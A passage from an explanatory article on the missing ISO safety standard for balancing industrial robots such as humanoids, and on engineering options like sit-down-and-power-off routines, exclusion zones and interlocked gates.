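No published ISO standard covers industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. BSI explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in industry. The committee is writing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These are two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the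 public.

In mid-2026 the document was a committee draft, the stage at which committee members comment before a wider vote. Part 1 covers the robot. Part 2, on integrating it into a workplace, will follow, so integrators may have rules for the robot before they have rules for the cell.

Humanoids may be deployed before the standard is ready. Koetsier (2026) writes in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that companies expect to take humanoids out of their safety cages within 18 months. Agility plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, just as the Machinery Regulation takes effect, with no harmonised standard for balancing robots to rely on. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), China wants at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, but it also wants regular deployment in representative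 settings by the end of 2026.

### Three ways to restore the argument

A developer could certify a controller that only keeps the robot standing. Standing is easier than walking, and engineers might manage it with conventional software on two independent safety-rated computers. They would have to show that the controller copes with a worker leaning on the robot, a slippery floor and a failing motor. It would also have to work for as long as anyone was nearby.

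Kneeling or sitting reduces that exposure. If the robot sits down in three seconds and then switches off, a technician freeing a jam depends on its balance for those three seconds instead of the full ten minutes the job might take. The movement itself may be riskier than standing still, and the robot needs floor space and either empty hands or a load it can put down safely. Designing the robot to fall gently is a weaker solution, because research on falling has concentrated on limiting damage to the robot, and a robot that survives a fall can still crush someone's foot. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids the problem where the floor is flat.

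Keeping people further away does not depend on the robot keeping its balance, but it takes a lot of space. Suppose an adult-sized humanoid can land on anyone within 2 metres, and the stop and fall together take 2 seconds. A person walks 3.2 metres in that time, so the sensors must detect people while they are still more than 5 metres from the robot. A workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres would then need about 130 square metres of clear space around it.

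A locked gate needs much less room. The fence has to be strong enough to contain a falling robot, and the gate stays locked until the robot has sat down in a cradle and its power is off. Anyone entering has to wait for the robot to reach the cradle, which is tolerable twice a shift but not every ten minutes. If the robot falls on the way, the controls can cut its power and unlock the gate once it is lying flat on the floor, but not if it is resting against the conveyor.
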